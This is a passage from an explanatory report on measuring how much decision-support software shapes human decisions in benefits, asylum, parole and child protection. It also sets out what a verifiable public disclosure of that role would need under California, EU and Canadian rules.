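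The Home Office interviewed staff to investigate over-reliance, and none of the interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them, and they can't notice the omission of a fact they never learned. The department also compared outcomes with and without summaries for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the whole pilot had only 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. If officials grant about half of all claims, a comparison of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the margin for a single nationality is wider.

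Specialists had checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. That was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it means the pilot couldn't show what staff do with a bad summary.

The Home Office could run a better test, modeled on the university experiment. It could take closed cases, prepare two accurate summaries of each transcript, and randomly assign officials to read one or the other. One summary might open with the applicant's account of persecution, and the other with the inconsistencies in that account. If officials who read the first version grant noticeably more claims, the summary has a substantial role in the decision, even though it contains no recommendation.

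### What the measures miss

All of these methods work best for decisions that staff make. Suppose the first invented office starts paying its 8,000 unflagged claims automatically. The 400 unflagged claims that staff used to reject now go through, and the agreement rate rises from 95 to 99 percent. The software now makes 80 percent of the office's decisions, but a blind review of the flagged claims would still attribute 1,000 rejections to the flag, because those claims are the same as before. To measure the change, the office would have to give staff a random sample of the claims it now pays automatically.

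A blind review can understate the software's effect if staff have learned to anticipate it. In the second office, blind reviewers rejected 93 percent of flagged claims, but after seeing thousands of flags, they may have come to suspect the same kinds of claims the software flags. If they would have rejected only 60 percent of these claims before the software arrived, it has added 700 rejections, of which the blind review detects 40.

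The office could check for this by borrowing reviewers who have never used the software, or by comparing decisions from before and after its introduction. The same problem can affect randomized trials. The judge in Dane County saw the PSA in half of the cases and may have started to apply its approach to the others, which would make its measured effect too small. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about how researchers should design trials when the same people use a tool repeatedly.

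Limited capacity can distort a trial in the other direction. If an agency can investigate only 100 families a week, showing a high score for one family may take an investigation away from another whose score is hidden. The gap between the two groups then overstates how much showing every family's score would change decisions.

Software can redirect people's attention without making them agree with it more often. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection teams access to a risk score for a random subset of 4,681 reported families. The teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which it was available. With access, they investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. An agreement rate or a threshold test would probably have made the tool's effect look very small.

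Yet children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that this was because the score already summarized the family's history, so the teams paid more attention to other information, such as changes in the family's circumstances. The tool had a large role in this case, and apparently a good one. Grimon and Mills could detect this only because they had the notes and could link the children to hospital records.

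### What an outsider can compute

| Measure | What it requires | Can an outsider compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and override rates | The output and the decision in every case | Yes, if the deployer recorded both and releases them |
| Average time per case | Staff hours and number of cases | Often, from staffing and workload totals |
| Jump at a threshold | Exact scores and decisions near the threshold | Yes, with case-level data |
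| Blind review | Case files without the output, and staff to review them | Rarely without the deployer |
| Showing or withholding the output | Control over what staff see | No |

The threshold method is probably the best option for outsiders, and they can sometimes use it even when the records lack the scores. Kentucky's court data contained only risk levels, but Albright rebuilt the underlying scores from each defendant's record and the published weights. This worked because the formula was a simple checklist, and it wouldn't work for a vendor's secret model.

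Outsiders can also imitate a blind review if the files are public. Worledge and colleagues trained law students to re-examine 188 debt cases that the Los Angeles court had already approved. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it would be a less reliable measure of software's influence, because the students had more time than the court's attorneys and might have decided differently for that reason alone. Outsiders usually can't do this with benefit claims and medical records, which are confidential.

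*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes the Dane County trial as one of very few experimental evaluations in criminal justice. Much of the other research relies on existing records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

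A deployer can't easily blame the shortage of blind reviews on cost. At 12 minutes per file, one caseworker could review the first office's 400 claims in 80 hours, or about two weeks.

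## What a disclosure needs before an outsider can check it

The statement "A human makes the final decision" is almost impossible to disprove. In the invented benefits office with 100 flagged claims a month, it is true no matter how many decisions the scores changed. But anyone with the case records could check a statement such as "Last month our caseworker paid 4 of 100 flagged claims and spent an average of 12 minutes on each." An organization whose staff really do decide should want to publish such figures as proof.

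Much of California's 2026 inventory can't be checked in this way. In the California Department of Technology's report, the unemployment office promises that if it detected any bias in its fraud software, "a thorough analysis would be performed", which no record could refute. The corrections department writes that it trains staff "never to use the score as the sole factor". Training materials could confirm that, but not what staff do afterward. The cannabis department compared its packaging checker with human inspectors on hundreds of images and reports "very comparable results", but it doesn't give the number of images on which they agreed, which would have told readers more.

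### The record, field by field

A disclosure that outsiders can check would need about nine fields. The table fills them in for the benefits office, with invented figures for appeals and the threshold.

| Field | The office's entry | Records that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether and when the office pays a flagged claim | Letters showing that staff used the score for something else |
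| What follows if nobody acts | The payment stays suspended, with no time limit | Payment logs |
| Who may override, and what it costs them | The caseworker, with a written justification and a supervisor's countersignature | The form on the screen; refused countersignatures |
| Staff targets tied to the output | None | Performance reviews and managers' emails |
| Cases and minutes per reviewer | 100 a month, 12 minutes each | Rosters and file-opening times |
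| Override rates in both directions | Paid 4 of 100 flagged claims; nobody reviewed the other 900 | The case log |
| Blind review | Without the scores, staff refused 30 of the same 100 claims | The reviewers' answer sheets |
| Appeals | 24 of the 96 people refused appealed, and 15 won | The tribunal's own count |
| Changes to thresholds | Lowered from 75 to 70 on March 1; monthly flags rose from 80 to 100 | The software's change history |

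A disclosure has to name the specific decision, because one score can serve several purposes and an organization may describe only the mildest. It also has to state what happens if nobody acts, because busy staff may not get to a case promptly. If a suspended payment resumed automatically after 14 days, a claimant with an overworked caseworker would wait two weeks. Under the office's actual rule, the flag has the effect of a refusal until somebody reverses it.

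Most organizations say who may override the software. They rarely say what burdens an override places on the person who makes it, so a reader can't tell whether staff can realistically use that power. A disclosure should also list any targets staff are given, for the same reason. Even an entry of "none" is useful, because a single email from a manager setting a target could disprove it.

Average minutes per case can hide very uneven reviews, so the office should also report the share of files that staff closed in under a minute. It should report override rates separately for each direction, because a combined rate would not reveal a pattern like the one among ICE's officers.

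Only the blind review directly measures the system's functional role. It is also the only field that takes much work to fill in, so an office might run the review once a year and fill in the other fields from records it already keeps.

A record of appeals needs to include the number of people who could have appealed as well as the number who won, since a reversal rate alone reveals little about the decisions nobody contested. A record of threshold changes needs to give the date and effect of each change. If ICE had published an entry for June 5, 2017, reading "the tool no longer recommends release", detainees' lawyers would have known about the change at once.

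### California's entry for a recidivism score

California's corrections department gives recidivism scores to the vast majority of prisoners, according to CalMatters (2025). One of its tools, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), estimates how likely a person is to be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole. The department's published entry for the tool covers some of the nine fields.

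| Field | Filled? | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Mostly | For a score of 5, exclusion from two reentry programs and "High Control" parole supervision; also priority for education and job training |
| What follows if nobody acts | By implication | The exclusion follows from the score |
| Who may override, and what it costs them | Partly | The department cannot change an automated score |
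| Staff targets | No | |
| Cases and minutes per reviewer | No | |
| Override rates | No | |
| Blind review | No | |
| Appeals | Partly | Where to send an appeal, but no numbers |
| Changes to thresholds | No | A mention of tests before software updates, without dates or effects |

The entry is franker than most descriptions in this account. It doesn't claim that a person weighs the score before excluding someone, and it says the department trains staff "on where to retrieve the score". A fixed rule requires little more training than that. Some of the blanks may mean that nobody reviews these cases, but "zero minutes" would be much more informative because a reader could rely on it.

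More importantly, the entry doesn't make clear whether anyone can admit a person with a score of 5 to a reentry program despite the rule. It also doesn't say how many people with that score otherwise qualified, so readers can't tell whether the exclusion affects 50 people a year or 5,000.

It also omits two uses of the score. According to a separate entry on the department's parole violation system, the CSRA score also factors into recommendations on how to respond to parole violations and whether to end parole. A prisoner who read only the CSRA entry wouldn't learn that a wrong score could count against him again years later.

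A prisoner appeals a computer-calculated score through the county that reported his criminal record. The county can presumably correct a conviction that isn't his, but it has no obvious way to change how much the formula counts a real one. If staff calculated the score by hand, he could use the department's ordinary appeal process, which makes the same score easier to dispute.

The department could probably add more information to the record easily. Its override report for the parole violation tool shows that it can count overrides where it allows them.

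### Why anyone should believe the figures

An organization can fill nine fields with false numbers, so an outsider needs records to check them against. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what those records might be. It draws on English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether officials reached a decision properly, not whether the result was right. Under that law, an official with the power to decide may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else, which is close to the distinction between decision support and rubber-stamping.

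Cobbe and colleagues divide a system's life into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and propose records for every stage. Most of the nine fields concern decision-making. They consider it essential to record "what actually occurs" when a system is used, because daily practice often differs from the manual. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who run a system never think to record how the organization uses it. Unwitting opacity may explain many of California's blanks better than concealment does.

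The basic record is a log with one row per case. Each row would hold the output the reviewer saw, the software version and its threshold, when the reviewer opened and closed the file, the decision, and the reason for it. An auditor can recompute the published totals from such a log and compare a sample of rows with the letters people received. If 5 percent of the rows were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

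A sample from the log can't reveal cases missing from it. To find those, the auditor has to start with people who received a decision and look for them in the log. Telling claimants that software scored them helps, because they can then ask whether their case appears and whether the entry is right. Cobbe and colleagues warn that an incomplete log can also mislead. If the benefits office logged its refusals but not the scores its caseworkers saw, a problem with the scores would look like the fault of one harsh caseworker.

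A named person should sign the record. In California, agencies' chief information officers, or officials in similar posts, played a large part in deciding which systems to report. Such an official knows what software the agency runs but may not know how a parole agent uses it. The manager of the people who act on the scores is better placed to certify review times and overrides, and would have good reason to find out both before signing.

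Auditors need a legal right to see the log, and there must be a penalty for false entries. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act give some of this access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. These bodies can obtain documentation that the act requires through the national regulator, which must request it from the vendor or deployer if necessary. The amendments also provide for fines on companies that give misleading answers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, but not for misleading answers to a reporter or a job applicant. With a signed public record, organizations would also risk a penalty for what they tell everyone else. The penalty should apply only to false or missing entries, because penalizing accurate but embarrassing ones would give organizations more reason to lie.

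### What existing laws require

#### Logs and deployers' duties in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a deployer can't avoid giving notice by saying that a human reviews the decisions.

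However, the logs may not include the human decision, which is the most useful thing to record. Article 12 is mainly about what the system does, so a log could show that the software gave an applicant 43 points at 10:14 without showing that the recruiter rejected her a minute later. Nobody can calculate an override rate from outputs alone. The article requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as some facial recognition. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given that the reporters who tested Sweden's fraud scores used seven-year-old records.

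Vendors don't yet have a full set of technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Supervision is also behind schedule, since several EU countries had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

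The duties in Articles 12 and 26 begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, but they will not apply to many existing systems. Under the European Union's amendments, the act's high-risk rules cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling copies of the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same, but a private employer could use a hiring tool released in 2026 for many years without having to keep its logs.

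The amendments also removed a useful field from the EU's public database, the summary of a vendor's reasons for claiming an exemption. The vendor must still name the exemption, but only the authorities can ask for the assessment behind it, so outsiders can't check whether the claim is justified. The change saves the vendor very little work, since it has to write the assessment anyway.

#### Explanations to the person affected

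The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer neither that information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. Another court, which had to enforce the judgment, asked the EU's top court what the firm had to provide.

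In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a firm must disclose about an automated credit assessment (case C-203/22). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell him how different data would have changed the result.

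A customer could compare an explanation such as "With one fewer unpaid bill, you would have passed" with his own records. But it explains only the credit assessment, not how the phone company used the result. He would need the company's override rate to learn whether it ever accepts people who fail the assessment.

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment settled when a credit score counts as an automated decision, but not how much the company must explain. Because the ruling builds on SCHUFA, it too covers only scores that count as automated decisions, so a customer may have no right to learn a score's logic if the lender gives the score only modest weight.

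Article 86 of the AI Act addresses functional role more directly. It covers significant decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A deployer's statement that a recruiter makes the final decision plainly wouldn't enable an applicant to do that.

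AlgoSoc, a site that publishes research on algorithms and society, is more skeptical. It argues that the right to an explanation may have little practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR's version. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The right also arguably starts before it covers any systems. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on an Austrian ministry's website, gave its start date as August 2, 2026. Later amendments kept that date but postponed until December 2027 the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

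#### Canada's impact assessment

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's design, its data, and how seriously and permanently its decisions could affect people. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, and at the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the results.

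This assessment is a better starting point than California's survey because a department must consider the consequences for people and put its answers on record. But the department answers most of the questionnaire before anyone has used the system on real cases, so the assessment is largely a forecast. The department can state that officers will be able to disagree with the software, but not how often they did. Departments must update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change, which would be a natural point to add review times and override rates.

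The Canadian rules still depend partly on how a department views its own system. They cover technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a department that considers its software only a display tool may conclude that the rules don't require an assessment. The questionnaire also gives fewer points to a system that supports an officer than to one that automates the whole decision, so a modest description of the system's role can lower the score that determines the department's duties.

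### What should trigger disclosure

Under California's inventory law, whether a system must be disclosed depends on the software and its role. A law could instead base disclosure on the decision. Every organization that refuses benefits, sets parole conditions or rejects job applicants would file a short record for each of those decisions, listing any software that acts on a case or whose output staff see. The organization would also report the system's role, and could not use that role as a reason to disclose nothing.

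Outsiders can check disclosures more easily when the duty to file depends on the decisions an agency makes rather than the software it uses. In the invented state, 20 of 180 agencies used a high-risk system and only 8 reported one, but outsiders couldn't tell which of the others should have reported. Suppose that 60 agencies, including those 20, make decisions on the law's list. If making such a decision triggers the duty, all 60 must file, and 40 of them write "no software". Legislators know which agencies run prisons and pay benefits, so they can name any that haven't filed. An agency with scoring software could still write "no software", but because that is a specific, signed statement, an outsider could challenge it with a contract or a screenshot.

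A list of decisions also has gaps. California's law names six areas of life as examples, and the California Department of Technology notes that taxes are not among them. The unemployment office and the cannabis department had to add categories for their systems. A list could also miss early steps, so it should include opening an investigation, suspending a payment and sending a file for extra checks, as well as the final refusal.

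Starting from the decision would also produce many filings of little interest. A town library doesn't need to fill in nine fields about how it suspends borrowing cards. The law can limit such filings by listing only decisions that seriously affect people and by letting organizations without relevant software file a one-line statement.

The decision seems the better trigger, at least for the short record. The system's role could then determine how much more the organization has to do, provided that evidence, not the organization's description, establishes that role. For example, an agency whose blind review found that the system had almost no effect could skip the next two years' reviews. That would also give agencies a reason to run a blind review.

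### Objections to disclosure

Most of the record would reveal no trade secrets, although vendors often object to disclosure on that ground. None of the nine fields requires a formula, its weights or the data behind it. Under C-203/22, a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

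The worry that applicants will game the system deserves more attention, but how serious it is depends on what the software scores. People can't change their past convictions to lower a CSRA score, while a fraudster can change what he puts on a benefit claim. The benefits office could publish the date of a threshold change and the number of extra flags, and keep the threshold itself private. Its entry on the 900 unreviewed claims is riskier to publish, because fraudsters could learn from it that nobody reviews unflagged claims. The office could address this by checking a few of those claims at random. At 12 minutes each, 18 checks a month would take less than four hours. The office could then truthfully say that any claim may be reviewed, and it would also learn which problems its software misses.

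A detailed log creates a security risk because it would show who was suspected of fraud or who reported a violent husband. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records might interest police or surveillance programs. They oppose recording everything, both to protect privacy and because too much information can hide what matters. They ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. For the nine fields, that would mean publishing totals, showing each person their own row, and reserving the full log for auditors. The organization should also record who opens the log and set a deletion date that leaves time for an audit.

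Small public bodies can fairly object to the cost of disclosure, and their figures may not mean much. If a town flags 40 claims a year and its staff override 4, the true override rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 23 percent. Fifty such towns using the same software could pool their logs. With 2,000 flagged claims and the same share overridden, the range narrows to about 9 to 11 percent. The vendor could build the log into the product so that no town has to design one. Pooling would hide a town whose staff never override the software, so an auditor should still check each town's records occasionally. The AI Act already lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, and a disclosure law could do the same for small public bodies.

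The most serious objection is that publishing override rates would turn them into quotas. Suppose a newspaper ranks benefits offices by how rarely their staff overrule the software, and a manager responds by ordering caseworkers to override 10 percent of flags. If 90 of 100 flags are right and busy staff pick 10 at random to override, they will on average fix 1 mistake and make 9 new ones. The office's accuracy falls from 90 to 82 percent, while its published override rate looks better. Staff could just as easily lengthen their recorded review times by leaving files open while they do something else.

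Regulators should never set a target for overrides, and should check whether staff override the right cases. An office could test this by taking 200 closed files, putting a wrong score on 20 of them, and asking staff who haven't seen the files to decide all 200. Staff who override 10 percent at random will catch about 2 of the 20 errors. If the office's staff catch 15 and leave most of the correct scores alone, the office has good evidence that its human check works. Because the cases are closed, the test doesn't cost any claimant a payment.
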